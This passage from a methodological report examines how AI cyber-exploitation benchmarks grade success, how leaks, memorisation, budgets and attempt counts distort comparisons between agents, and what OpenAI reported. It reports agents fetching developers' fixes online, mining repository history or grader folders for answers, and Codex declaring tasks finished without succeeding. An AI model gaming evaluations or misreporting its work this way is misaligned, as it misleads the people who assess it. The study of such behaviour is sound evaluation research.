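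Public tests mostly use one of three rules. Under an any-damage rule, the agent succeeds if it causes any of a fixed list of harms, through any bug. Under a target-only rule, it has to exploit the bug the testers chose for the task. Under a known-list rule, it can exploit any bug the testers have recorded in that software.

| Rule | Target bug | Another recorded bug | Unrecorded bug | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
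| Any-damage | Counts if it causes listed harm | Counts if it causes listed harm | Counts if it causes listed harm | CVE-Bench |
| Target-only | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | CyberGym |
| Known-list | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | BountyBench's Detect Indicator |

Suppose a web shop has ten exploitable bugs. The testers know about four of them and have chosen one of those four as the target. A blind agent exploits one of the ten in 60% of its runs, and each bug is equally likely. The same runs score 60% under the any-damage rule, 60% × 4/10 = 24% under the known-list rule and 60% × 1/10 = 6% under the target-only rule. Real agents tend to hit the easiest bugs first, so the target-only score would be lower for a hard target and higher for an easy one.

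An agent with a description usually tries to exploit the target, so the choice of rule matters much less in the full-advisory condition. If the agent in this example exploited the target in 70% of its runs with a description, the description would seem to add 10 percentage points under the any-damage rule and 64 under the target-only rule.

### Any damage counts in CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues built CVE-Bench from 40 web vulnerabilities published within about six weeks in 2024, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The instructions list eight goals, and the agent can succeed by achieving any one of them: taking the site down, reading protected files, creating a file on the server, reading a secret database table, changing the database, logging in as the administrator, raising an ordinary account's privileges, or making the server contact a forbidden address.

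The case for this rule is that a single flaw often allows several attacks. An agent that gets into a database might read it, change it or use it to log in, and a grader that checked for only one of these would mark some successful attacks as failures. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a grader recognise every outcome a successful attack could produce.

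CVE-Bench tested three scaffolds with a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, allowing 30 steps per attempt and repeating each experiment five times. The best scores were 13% blind and 25% with the CVE description, or about five and ten of the 40 bugs. The Wilson intervals, 5% to 26% and 14% to 40%, overlap substantially. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best score with the description, but this is probably an error, since the results section and conclusion both give 13% as the blind score.

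The description doubled the best score here, while in the April 2024 experiment it multiplied the score by 13. The grader may explain part of the difference, since a blind agent in CVE-Bench can score with any bug that leads to one of the eight goals.

AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold that has the model plan and criticise its own steps, scored higher at five attempts without the descriptions than with them. No score without descriptions was above 13%, so AutoGPT must have scored below 13% with them, and the 25% came from another scaffold. Zhu and colleagues found in the logs that the agent without descriptions had exploited easier vulnerabilities than the ones described. A description can apparently lower a score by steering the agent towards a hard vulnerability when exploiting an easier one would also count as success.

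The paper's example is CVE-2024-37831, a flaw in one page of a payroll program that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. AutoGPT instead got in through a similar flaw in the login form, and the grader accepted the administrator login. The paper is inconsistent about what the agent was told. The results section uses the case to explain AutoGPT's high blind score, but the case study places it in the setting with the description. If the case study is right, a success in the full-advisory condition doesn't show that the agent exploited the bug in the advisory.

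The tools also affect which bugs a blind agent finds. One of the three scaffolds was the team of agents from the 2024 follow-up, now with sqlmap, a program that automatically finds and exploits database injection flaws. Reading the secret table made up 68% of its successes without the descriptions and 30% with them. Without the descriptions, it seems to have relied on attacks its best tool could carry out. Its blind score therefore depends a good deal on how many of the 40 applications have a flaw that sqlmap can exploit.

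An any-damage rule also needs reliable checks for each kind of damage, and CVE-Bench's had two serious faults. One check was meant to detect attacks that make a database pause and then measure the delay. It searched the database log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without having run. In *Establishing Best Practices*, Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of 40 tasks. That error is larger than the best published scores of 13% and 25%, so it must have affected other runs or another version of the benchmark.

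The other fault was that the grader couldn't distinguish between the web application contacting the forbidden address, which the agent was supposed to make it do, and the agent contacting that address directly. Blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%. A blind agent is probably more likely than one with a description to benefit from such faults, because it tries more kinds of attack.

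### Damage that a general list leaves out

Some harm doesn't fit a general list. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. Until a fix in 2026, its Android app accepted location reports from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could make the owner appear to be home. A grader that checked only for crashes or stolen files would have missed this attack.

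To deal with this, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, studied 13 Android apps, worked out what each one must never allow and wrote 495 hidden, app-specific checks, which they call probes. For Home Assistant, one probe checks whether the recorded location has changed after the attack. A probe tests for a type of harm, so it can also catch bugs that nobody knew about when the team wrote it.

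The test covered five agents, all blind, with two attempts at each task. The best, OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol, set off a probe in seven of the 13 apps (54%) when it had no source code and attacked from a malicious app on the same phone. When it attacked from outside with an ordinary account, it succeeded against two of 12.

In the malicious-app setting, the team also ran general probes for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records. None of the 80 successful runs triggered one, so every agent would have scored zero if the team had used only those probes. This is a strong argument against relying on a short standard list of harms, at least for phone apps.

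A longer list of probes also creates more chances for one to go off by mistake. To test for this, the team replayed a do-nothing attack in every combination of app and setting, and no probe went off. Missed attacks are harder to rule out, because an attack that sets off no probe may still have broken a rule that the team didn't think to check.

### Only the target counts in CyberGym

In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues require an input that crashes the unpatched version of a program but not the patched one. If both versions crash, the agent has usually hit some other bug.

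This works well when the agent has a description. At level 0, the blind level, the agent gets feedback only from the old version, so if it triggers the wrong bug, it sees a crash and has little reason to keep looking. GPT-4.1's 3.5% at this level is therefore a lower bound on how often it could crash the programs through any bug.

Nobody has regraded those runs to count every crash, but other results suggest the difference could be large. In most of their runs, Wang and colleagues told the agent which bug to reproduce. Even so, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions, across 60 projects. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest versions. After removing duplicates, the team had a handful of previously unreported bugs.

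The paper's introduction reports ten new bugs, but the detailed account reports nine. Nine fits better with the paper's total of 34 new bugs, because the other 25 came from the separate search of current software. The introduction also reports 17 incomplete patches, while the abstract and the detailed account report 18.

The other 724 inputs no longer crashed the latest versions. Many had probably hit real bugs that developers later fixed, and the grader gave no credit for them. These inputs don't give a rate of off-target finds, because many may trigger the same few bugs and the paper doesn't report how many inputs the agents tried in total.

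Comparing two versions also relies on a patch that fixes the whole bug and no others. When the team found an incomplete patch, they used the first version that completely removed the bug instead. If a patch fixes two bugs, an agent could score with the wrong one. The team tried to prevent this by dropping patches whose commit messages described more than one fix.

When a flaw doesn't crash anything, a grader can check for the effect of exploiting it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) does this for 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, which let a user do something that the application's own rules should forbid. The agent is told to look for logic flaws, but not which bug is the target or how the grader works. In some runs, it receives a confirmation once the target effect has occurred. The confirmation doesn't describe the bug, but an agent that has found a different one can infer from the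 lack of confirmation that it should continue, which an agent at CyberGym's level 0 can't know.

### Any bug on a known list counts in BountyBench

In BountyBench's Detect task, Zhang and colleagues use a less strict rule than CyberGym's. Some systems contain several known flaws, and the agent can succeed with any one of them. Under the Detect Indicator, the agent's script must report success on the original system and failure on at least one version in which the team has repaired a known flaw.

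In Lunary, for example, a successful script deleted another user's project and confirmed that it was gone. The deletion failed on the version with the missing permission check restored. Only that repair stopped the attack, so the bug it exploited was the missing check.

An any-damage grader would have had trouble with the Lunary bug. Zhang and colleagues say their checks for general damage, such as lost data, would not have caught it by themselves.

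The comparison with repaired versions also protects against false claims. A script that always reports success will do so on the repaired versions too, so it is rejected. But an unreliable script could pass by luck if it happened to fail on a repaired version. This risk grows with the number of repaired versions, because failing on one of them is enough to pass.

The Detect Indicator's main weakness is that it can't recognise a bug nobody has added to the list. An attack through such a bug works on the original system and on every repaired version, so the indicator can't distinguish it from a false claim. The agent gets no credit unless the attack also causes damage that the team monitors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that adding a system or a task can take tens of hours.

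The blind scores of 0% to 12.5% therefore leave out some real finds, and the only way to count them is to read the rejected scripts. The scores would also rise as the team recorded more flaws, even if the agents didn't improve. Scores based on a list of known flaws are comparable only if they use the same version of the list.

### Separating discovery from exploitation in AgentXploit-Bench

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source AI agent projects. The benchmark applies a target-only rule in three modes, which shows where a blind agent fails. In the analysis-only and end-to-end modes, the agent is not given the CVE or issue number, the description, the vulnerable function, the text of any exploit, discussion of the patch or the conditions for success on that target.

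| Mode | What the agent receives | What it must do | AgentXploit's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis-only | The code | Report where an attacker's input enters and what dangerous operation it reaches | 71.8% |
| Exploit-only | A running copy and full details of the vulnerability | Carry out the attack | 88.0% |
| End-to-end | The code and a running copy | Find the vulnerability and carry out the attack | 59.3% |

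The scores are averages over three runs with one attempt at each task. The system has two agents built on GPT-5.1 Codex. One reads the code and writes up possible attacks, and the other tries them on the running copy. A separate program checks the result, for example by comparing a secret the agent retrieved with the real one.

To pass the end-to-end mode, a system must report the target vulnerability and then exploit it. Liang and colleagues require this so that a system can't report one bug and get credit for exploiting a different, easier one. An attack like AutoGPT's on the payroll program would not pass.

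Exploit-only is a generous version of the full-advisory condition. In one example, the agent is told which function is vulnerable, what the mistake in it is and what kind of input to send. Without this information, the system's score fell from 88.0% to 59.3%. That drop is far smaller than the one from 87% to 7% in April 2024, though the model, the bugs and the access to source code were all different.

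The three modes also allow the same calculation as for the 2024 experiment. If the details only help with finding the bug, the end-to-end score should be roughly

71.8% × 88.0% ≈ 63%

and the actual score was 59.3%. In 2024, GPT-4 managed 7% where the calculation gave 13% to 29%. AgentXploit seems to lose little once it has found the bug. In the first end-to-end run, it found 52 of the 72 targets and exploited 43 of those, or 83%, close to its 88% with full details. Most of its failures, 20 of 29, came from not finding the target.

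OpenAI's Codex, running the same model as a single agent, scored 38.4% end to end. In 92 of its 216 runs, it declared that it was finished when it had not succeeded, and in 88 of those it still had budget left. In some of these runs, it may have found a real bug that wasn't the target. When Liang and colleagues gave Codex the same token budget as AgentXploit and told it to continue until the checking program confirmed success or the budget ran out, it scored 46.3%.

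An agent that is told nothing can't know which of several bugs is the target, so a score that counts only the target bug depends on how many guesses the agent gets. AgentXploit can report several possible attacks on each task and keep trying until the checking program accepts one. An agent limited to one submission would probably score lower even if it were just as good at finding bugs.

More guesses also mean more false reports, which the scores don't show. The researchers reviewed all five of the system's reports on one project, OpenHands. Two described vulnerabilities within the benchmark's scope, one described a real problem outside it, and two were wrong. That makes 40% of the reports correct if only vulnerabilities in scope count, and 60% if any security problem does. Five reports are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the grading rule can change the false-alarm rate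 as well as the success rate. Across the benchmark, the system also found eight vulnerabilities that weren't targets, which the researchers listed separately.

### Matching the rule to the question

An any-damage rule suits a company that wants to know whether an agent could break into its product, because it doesn't matter to the company which bug the agent uses. The checks should cover the harm that matters for that product, as the probes in MobileCybench do. The score is weak evidence of how the agent would do against another product, since one easy bug may account for most of it.

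A target-only rule is better for testing whether an agent would have found a particular bug, such as one that went unnoticed for years. It also keeps the task the same with or without a description, so it is the natural choice for measuring how much the description helps. But it may exaggerate that benefit, because a description also tells the agent which of several real bugs will count.

A known-list rule fits an audit, which measures what share of the flaws an agent would catch. The list should be as complete as possible, and the test should count every listed flaw the agent finds. BountyBench's Detect task falls short because an agent passes by finding just one.

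Testers can save the agents' attacks and apply more than one scoring rule afterwards. In MobileCybench, Zhang and colleagues check whether each saved attack caused harm, then replay the successful ones on versions with and without the fixes for 24 known vulnerabilities. The replays linked the attacks to 19 bugs, three of which accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. With this method, a tester could report all three scores from one set of runs, and readers could see how much of a blind score came from bugs other than the target.

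### Why a list of new bugs has no success rate

The most impressive blind results are often previously unknown bugs. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. The team confirmed seven new bugs from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Both models found four of the same bugs, so the total was 25.

Dividing 25 by 431 gives 5.8%, which is a yield, meaning the number of bugs found for a given amount of searching. A yield can help someone decide whether a search is worth the money, and it can show that one model did better than another on the same software. It isn't a success rate, because it doesn't measure what share of the bugs a model found. Some projects may have had no bug that an agent could trigger, and others may have had dozens, so when an agent found nothing, nobody knows whether it missed a bug or there was nothing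 to find.

The overlap between the two models allows a rough guess at the missing total. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven bugs, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the bugs within reach of such models, the total would be

22 / (4/7) ≈ 39

The estimate is very loose because it rests on only seven bugs. The Wilson interval for GPT-5's share runs from 25% to 84%, which puts the total anywhere from 26 to 88. The method also assumes that the two models search independently, but both probably find the easiest bugs first, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out bugs that neither model could have found.

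Testers can calculate a success rate if they plant the bugs themselves, because they then know the total. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams found 54 of the 70 planted bugs, or 77%. But people wrote those bugs for a contest, and they may be easier or harder to find than the ones developers leave behind by accident.

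## What must be controlled before scores from two conditions can be compared?

Comparing two scores measures the effect of a description only if the agent without it lacked that information and nothing else differed between the tests. An agent that isn't given the description can still learn about the bug from its training data, the web or a stray file, and a difference in tools or budget can change a score as much as a description does.

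In the described arm of an experiment, the agent gets the full advisory, and in the blind arm it gets nothing about the bug. A leak usually helps the blind arm more, because the agent in the described arm already has most of what leaks. This makes the description look less useful than it is. But a leak can also make the description look more useful than it is. In the April 2024 experiment, the agent had web search in both arms, but only the agent with the CVE description knew what to search for. If it was fetching public exploits, as Rohlf suspected, web search made the drop from 87% to 7% larger.

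The main leaks, with a way to detect and close each one, are:

| Source | What the agent may learn | How to detect it | How to close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | An old advisory, fix or exploit | Compare blind scores on bugs from before and after the knowledge cutoff | Use newer bugs, or change the code |
| Web access | The advisory or a public exploit | Search the transcripts for outside requests | Block all traffic except to the model and the target |
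| Version numbers | Which known bugs apply | Give a model only the product and version, and ask what is wrong with it | Remove them, or move the bug to another version |
| Repository history | The later fix, or an earlier fix for a similar bug | Search the history for the fix, and the transcripts for history commands | Replace the history with a single commit |
| File names and stray files | The CVE number, the patch or a reference exploit | Search everything the agent can read for the CVE number and the fix | Use neutral names and store the grader's files elsewhere |
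| Supplied documents | The type of flaw, or a technique that works on it | Ask someone who hasn't seen the bug to guess it from the documents | Choose the documents before the bugs, and use the same set throughout |
| Grader feedback | Whether it has found the right bug | Check what the agent changed after each reply | Return only what a real target would reveal |
| The goal | The type of flaw | Ask a model to guess the type from the goal alone | Give every task the same list of goals |

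### What a model may remember

To test whether models were recalling bugs from their training data, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success rates on CyberGym bugs from before and after its knowledge cutoff. They did this for the four models with more than 50 bugs after the cutoff.

| Model | Bugs from before the cutoff | Bugs from after the cutoff | Chance of a gap this large if the cutoff made no difference |
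| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 13% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 86% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 77% |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs, which is some evidence that memory of the older ones didn't inflate their scores. The known PoCs were about the same length in both groups, so the newer bugs don't seem to have been easier. But there are few newer bugs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 11 out of 88 on them has a Wilson interval of about 7% to 21%. Memory could still account for several points of its score on the older bugs.

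The bigger limitation is that every agent in this comparison had a description of the bug. A model that remembered an old advisory would have gained little from it, because the description already contained most of the same information. But a blind agent, which gets no description, is effectively in the full-advisory condition if it recalls the advisory. These results therefore can't rule out that memory raises scores in the blind condition.

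The only blind check in CyberGym is on GPT-4.1, which solved about 3.5% of the bugs from before its knowledge cutoff and about the same share of those from after it. It solved only five of the newer bugs, so its true success rate on those could be as low as 1.5%. Remembering the older bugs from training could therefore have more than doubled its score on them without showing up in this check.

Using the same model in both conditions doesn't solve the problem, since remembering a CVE helps a blind agent more than one given a description. Liang and colleagues note that AgentXploit and Codex ran on the same model and so had the same memories. This is a reasonable defence when comparing two blind systems, but not when comparing a blind agent with one given a description. They also point out that an agent has to carry out a working attack, not just recite a CVE, but an agent that remembers the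 CVE could still know where to look. They don't claim that their test is free of contamination.

Older bugs may also be harder or easier than newer ones. On *JavaVulBench* (2026), a test of finding flaws in Java code, the four strongest models scored higher on vulnerabilities published after their cutoffs, perhaps because the older ones were harder. If so, equal scores before and after a cutoff could hide some memorisation. A tester can check for a difference in difficulty by also running an older model whose cutoff predates both groups. Any difference between its scores on the two groups must come from the bugs.

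A more direct check is to show the model part of a text and see whether it can complete the rest. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a flaw in a software component is exploitable, ran this check on the public discussions behind its tasks and found no meaningful evidence of memorisation. But a model may remember the gist of an advisory without being able to recite it, so failing to complete the text is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it.

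### Changing the code so that old answers stop working

*PatchBench* reports signs that models recalled known fixes in repair tasks. On an older benchmark, an average of 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' original fixes, compared with 11% when the models saw only the relevant code and had no tools. The paper suggests that the extra context in a full repository may help a model recall the fix. But some matches may not come from memory, because many fixes are a single obvious check, and an agent that can test its work may arrive at the same one.

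To remedy this, they moved each old bug into the newest version of the project where it still fits. They then renamed variables, rewrote loops and reordered blocks until the original fix could no longer be applied, so an agent that remembers the fix still has to adapt it.

Changes meant to preserve a program's behaviour work less well for exploitation tests, because an input that crashed the old program may also crash the new one. A tester who wants to block remembered exploits should run the public exploits against the altered program, and change the input format or web addresses if any still work.

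Moving a bug to a newer version also makes the version number misleading. In the Tutor LMS example, an agent that sees version 2.7.0 and remembers which versions the advisory covers can infer that a permission check is missing. If the tester moves the flaw to a later version, the public record lists that version as safe. Hiding the version isn't always more realistic, since real attackers can often find it. A tester who leaves it visible should say so when reporting a blind score.

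### Looking up the answer

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, traced several leaks through the logs of agents repairing old bugs. The same leaks would help an agent exploit the bugs. In one case, Claude Code ran with its default settings, which allow web access. Its first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the developers' fix.

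An agent with a terminal can download web pages with ordinary commands even when its web tools are turned off, so the tester has to block the network itself. None of the benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed did this.

Zhu and colleagues checked for lookups by hand in the June 2024 follow-up, which had 14 bugs and five attempts at each. That isn't feasible with thousands of runs, but an automated search of the transcripts can replace it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counted any successful run as a failure if it used certain commands for reading a repository's history that couldn't be disabled. The rule is simple, but it also fails agents that looked and found nothing useful. A blind agent may explore more and lose more successes this way, so a tester should report how many runs the rule changed in each condition.

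Repository history can reveal the answer even if the network is closed. In another case from Le and colleagues, the bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the history for it and found an old commit with the same change the new bug needed. Removing only the commits made after the vulnerable version would not have prevented this. BountyBench's agents also get the history up to the vulnerable version, which leaves out the fix but may include fixes for similar bugs.

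*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect of this leak on SWE-Bench-Pro, a test of general software repair whose public version includes future commits. Removing those commits lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points. Other models' scores hardly changed. But two Qwen models, when told to inspect the history, scored 17 and 21 points higher with the leak than without it. The leak's effect therefore depends on whether an agent looks at the history, and a blind agent has more reason to look because it has been told nothing about the vulnerability.

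An agent can sometimes find the answer in the testers' own files. In an early version of their test, Le and colleagues let the agent read a folder that also held the grader's materials. On one bug, the agent's first six actions were all in that folder, and its repair was identical to the developers' patch. A CVE number in the name of a folder or container could be nearly as helpful to an agent that remembers the CVE or can look it up. Wang and colleagues stripped issue numbers from CyberGym's descriptions, and the samples they checked by hand were clean.

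### Hints from the testers

In the June 2024 follow-up, the researchers gave each specialist five or six documents from the web. They say they chose documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", which could mean the type of attack or the actual bug. They also adapted the prompts to each vulnerability.

The choice of specialists may have been a hint too. By the paper's labels, nine of the 14 bugs were cross-site scripting, database injection or cross-site request forgery, and the team had a specialist for each. A security tester would probably choose those specialists anyway, since these are common flaws. But removing the documents cut the success rate per attempt by more than half, and it's unclear how much of that drop came from losing general knowledge and how much from losing hints. If someone who hadn't seen the bugs had chosen the documents and specialists, this uncertainty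 wouldn't exist.

Grader feedback can be harmless if it matches what an attacker would see anyway. In CyberGym, the agent submits an input and gets back the program's output and exit code, which an attacker could get by running the program themselves. Feedback on whether the input triggered the right bug gives the agent information that no attacker would have.

In CyberGym, the agent's goal is to produce an input that crashes the program, which suggests that the flaw is a memory error. A tester can measure how much a goal reveals by having a model guess the flaw from the goal alone and comparing its accuracy with a baseline. The most common crash type in CyberGym accounts for 458 of the 1,507 bugs, so a model that always named it would be right 30% of the time. CVE-Bench mostly avoids revealing the flaw through the goal by listing the same eight goals in every task.

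### Change only the information

Once the leaks are closed, both conditions should use the same bugs, model version, scaffold, tools, grader and budget. The general instructions should also match, since they can affect scores a lot. Le and colleagues ran their repair test with and without instructions for building and testing the software. On the C and C++ bugs, the agent stopped the known crash in 23 of 25 cases with the instructions and in 18 without them. The instructions made little difference on the Go and Rust bugs, where building the software is more standardised.

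The gain of five bugs may be due to chance. Even if the instructions helped on five bugs and hurt on none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16. Still, a tester who gave such instructions only to the agents that received the description could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for that of the description.

An agent given a description also learns that a bug exists. A third arm can measure the effect of that knowledge alone by adding one sentence to the blind prompt, saying that the software contains at least one exploitable vulnerability.

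The tester should start every run from a fresh copy of the software, so that nothing remains from an earlier attempt. It also helps to alternate between the two conditions rather than finish one before starting the other, because a company may update its model partway through.

### Why an equal budget may favour the described arm

Suppose each agent gets 100 steps, finding a bug takes about 40, and exploiting it takes about 50. The agent given a description of the bug can start on the exploit almost immediately and has time for two tries. The agent without one has 60 steps left after finding the bug, enough for only one try. Part of the gap between their scores then comes from the step limit, and a higher limit would shrink the gap.

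In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 ran an average of 31.7 basic search commands per task without the vulnerability description, 30.1 with it, and 22.1 when it also had the crash trace. The description saved little searching by this count, perhaps because the agent still had to read the code to build an input.

The 100-step limit mattered, since nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs with the description ended close to it without success. Wang and colleagues consider the limit reasonable because most successes came between steps 20 and 80. But they show this only for agents given the description, and successful runs without it may take longer.

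A larger token budget can help a blind agent. When Liang and colleagues quadrupled Codex's token limit in the end-to-end mode, its success rate rose from 38.4% (83 of 216 runs) to 45.8% (99 of 216).

A time limit can be unfair in less obvious ways. Le and colleagues noticed that some Claude Code runs were strangely slow. Before each terminal command, the program tried to call a second model that their setup couldn't reach, and it waited about two minutes before going ahead. Under a time limit, this delay uses up more time in whichever condition runs more commands.

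Equal budgets are still useful because they show how much a description helps someone with a fixed amount to spend. It is best to report both arms at several budgets. If the blind agent catches up when given four times the budget, the description mainly saved work. If its score levels off far below that of the agent given the description, it probably can't find some of the bugs on any realistic budget.

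### How repeated attempts change the gap

The number of attempts can change the comparison even more. If an agent has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In April 2024, an agent given a description of the vulnerability succeeded on roughly 40% of its attempts, while an agent without the description succeeded on roughly 2%.

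| Attempts per task | Described | Blind | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.0% | 2.0% | 20 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 9.6% | 9.6 | 82.6 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 63.6% | 1.6 | 36.4 |

The agents are equally skilled in every row, but the description seems to multiply the success rate by 20 in the first row and by only 1.6 in the last. The gap in percentage points more than doubles and then shrinks again. A report that gives only one row could make the description look essential or merely convenient, depending on which row it gives.

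Real attempts aren't this independent, because some bugs are much harder than others. Suppose the blind agent's 2% comes from succeeding 40% of the time on the easiest 5% of tasks and never on the rest. After 50 attempts it will have solved about 5% of the tasks, not 64%, and the ratio will still be about 20. The average success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to predict what more attempts would achieve.

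Testers should therefore publish the number of successes on each task. If an agent succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimate of its pass@k on that task, for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. Averaging over the tasks gives the overall score, so a reader can compare two reports that used different numbers of attempts.

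The same effect probably explains why the agent team's lead over the single blind agent in the 2024 follow-up was much larger per attempt than at pass@5.

### Compare the arms one task at a time

Comparing the arms bug by bug, as with the April 2024 results, gives a more precise answer than comparing totals. Take an invented test of 40 tasks, with one attempt per task in each arm:

| | Blind agent succeeds | Blind agent fails | Total |
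| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Described agent succeeds | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Described agent fails | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The described agent solved 22 tasks (55%) and the blind agent solved 12 (30%). If we treat these as two separate groups, the Wilson intervals overlap (about 40% to 69% and 18% to 45%), so the evidence of a difference looks weak.

Twenty-six of the tasks came out the same way in both arms, so they don't show which arm did better. Of the other 14, the described agent alone solved 12 and the blind agent alone solved two. If the description made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way. By McNemar's exact test, a split of 12 to two or worse, in either direction, would then occur about once in 77 tries.

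The description added (12 − 2) / 40 = 25 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 42 points. It almost certainly helped, but 40 tasks are too few to show how much.

The totals alone can't provide this. Suppose the agents had again solved 22 and 12 tasks, but only two of the same ones. The split would be 20 to 10, which chance would produce about one time in 10. If a paper reports only the two success rates, readers can't tell which case occurred.

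The two tasks that only the agent without the description solved deserve a close reading. That agent may have been lucky, exploited a different bug or found a leak, or the description may have misled the other agent. Running the condition with the description twice shows how many task results change by chance.

The task should be the unit of comparison even when an agent makes several attempts at each one. Five attempts at each of 40 bugs provide fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence, because an agent that fails once for lack of some skill will probably fail again. Bugs from the same project can also be alike. Ten projects supply about 38% of CyberGym's bugs, and Wang and colleagues checked that their conclusions held when every project counted equally.

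### Scores with no room to move

If scores in both conditions are near zero, the tasks are too hard to show what effect the description has, which is called a floor effect. For example, BountyBench's no-information step barely distinguishes between agents because nearly all of them scored close to zero. Zhang and colleagues expect this to change as agents improve, with full-report scores clustering near the top and low-information scores spreading out.

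The opposite problem is a ceiling effect. Le and colleagues found that giving the agent a PoC raised its success at repairing Go bugs from 69.4% to 95.2%, but made no difference on C and C++ bugs. They attribute this to format, since the Go PoCs were readable programs and most of the C and C++ PoCs were opaque files. That is plausible, but the agent had already repaired 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs without a PoC, so even a perfect hint could have added only two.

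Ceilings also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose a description raises a weak agent's score from 10% to 40% and a strong agent's from 80% to 95%. The weak agent gains twice as many percentage points, but the strong agent solves three quarters of the tasks it had been failing, compared with a third for the weak agent.

A small trial run can show whether the tasks are too hard or too easy. The tester shouldn't then keep only the tasks that the agent solved when given a description, because that would favour the condition with the description in the comparison.

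### What to report

Le and colleagues suggest that reports on repair tests should include the exact prompts, the tools and network access, the source of the code and how the testers cleaned it, the grading rule and an analysis of the failures. For a comparison between two information conditions, a useful report would include:

- the full prompt for each arm, with any documents, logins and grader feedback
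- the model version, scaffold, tools and network access
- what the testers removed from the code, history and file names
- the disclosure date of each bug and the model's knowledge cutoff, with a separate blind score for newer bugs
- the leak checks, and how many runs the testers excluded from each arm
- the grading rule, including whether other bugs count
- the budget per attempt, and how many runs in each arm reached the limit
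- the number of attempts and successes for each task
- how many tasks the agent solved in both arms, in only one and in neither

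## Which conditions do developers and government testers use, and what have they found?

OpenAI has used both blind and full-advisory tests to judge how dangerous its models are. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts on CVE-Bench with no information about the vulnerabilities. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test that supplies the description and the patch. The model also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system.

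OpenAI published these results in system cards, which developers release with new models to report on testing and risks. It compares the results with the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### OpenAI's blind runs of CVE-Bench

OpenAI described its version of the test in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025). The agent, running GPT-5.2-Codex, got a general description of its task but no details of the vulnerability and no source code, so it had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical trouble with the other six. It made three attempts at each and reported pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

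Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported results from the same set-up. The new model scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the difference is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be luck.

OpenAI still rated the two models differently. It placed GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level for cybersecurity because the model wasn't consistent enough, and its CVE-Bench result fell short of OpenAI's threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex's slightly greater consistency on CVE-Bench a potential sign of High capability, although three runs are weak evidence of a real difference. The improvement was clearer in a separate test of longer attacks on simulated networks,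 where the share of scenarios solved rose from 53% to 80%.

OpenAI's security experts considered the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward, so OpenAI used the benchmark to measure consistency and therefore counted single attempts. An attacker who fails often is slower and easier to detect, even if one attempt in five succeeds.

The best blind score in the original CVE-Bench paper was 13%, with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The rise to GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% is too large for differences between the tests to explain. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six of the missing tasks, it would still have solved about 31 of 40. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected the grading faults that Zhu and colleagues found, which had inflated results by 13 tasks. Subtracting all 13 would still leave 18 of 40, or 45%.

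Memorization is harder to rule out, since the vulnerabilities became public in 2024 and a model released in 2026 was probably trained on their advisories.

### The tests that replaced it

By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models scored so high on CVE-Bench that it no longer distinguished between them, and OpenAI retired it. The replacements include tests at both ends of the range of information given to agents. The table leaves out scores that OpenAI shows only in charts.

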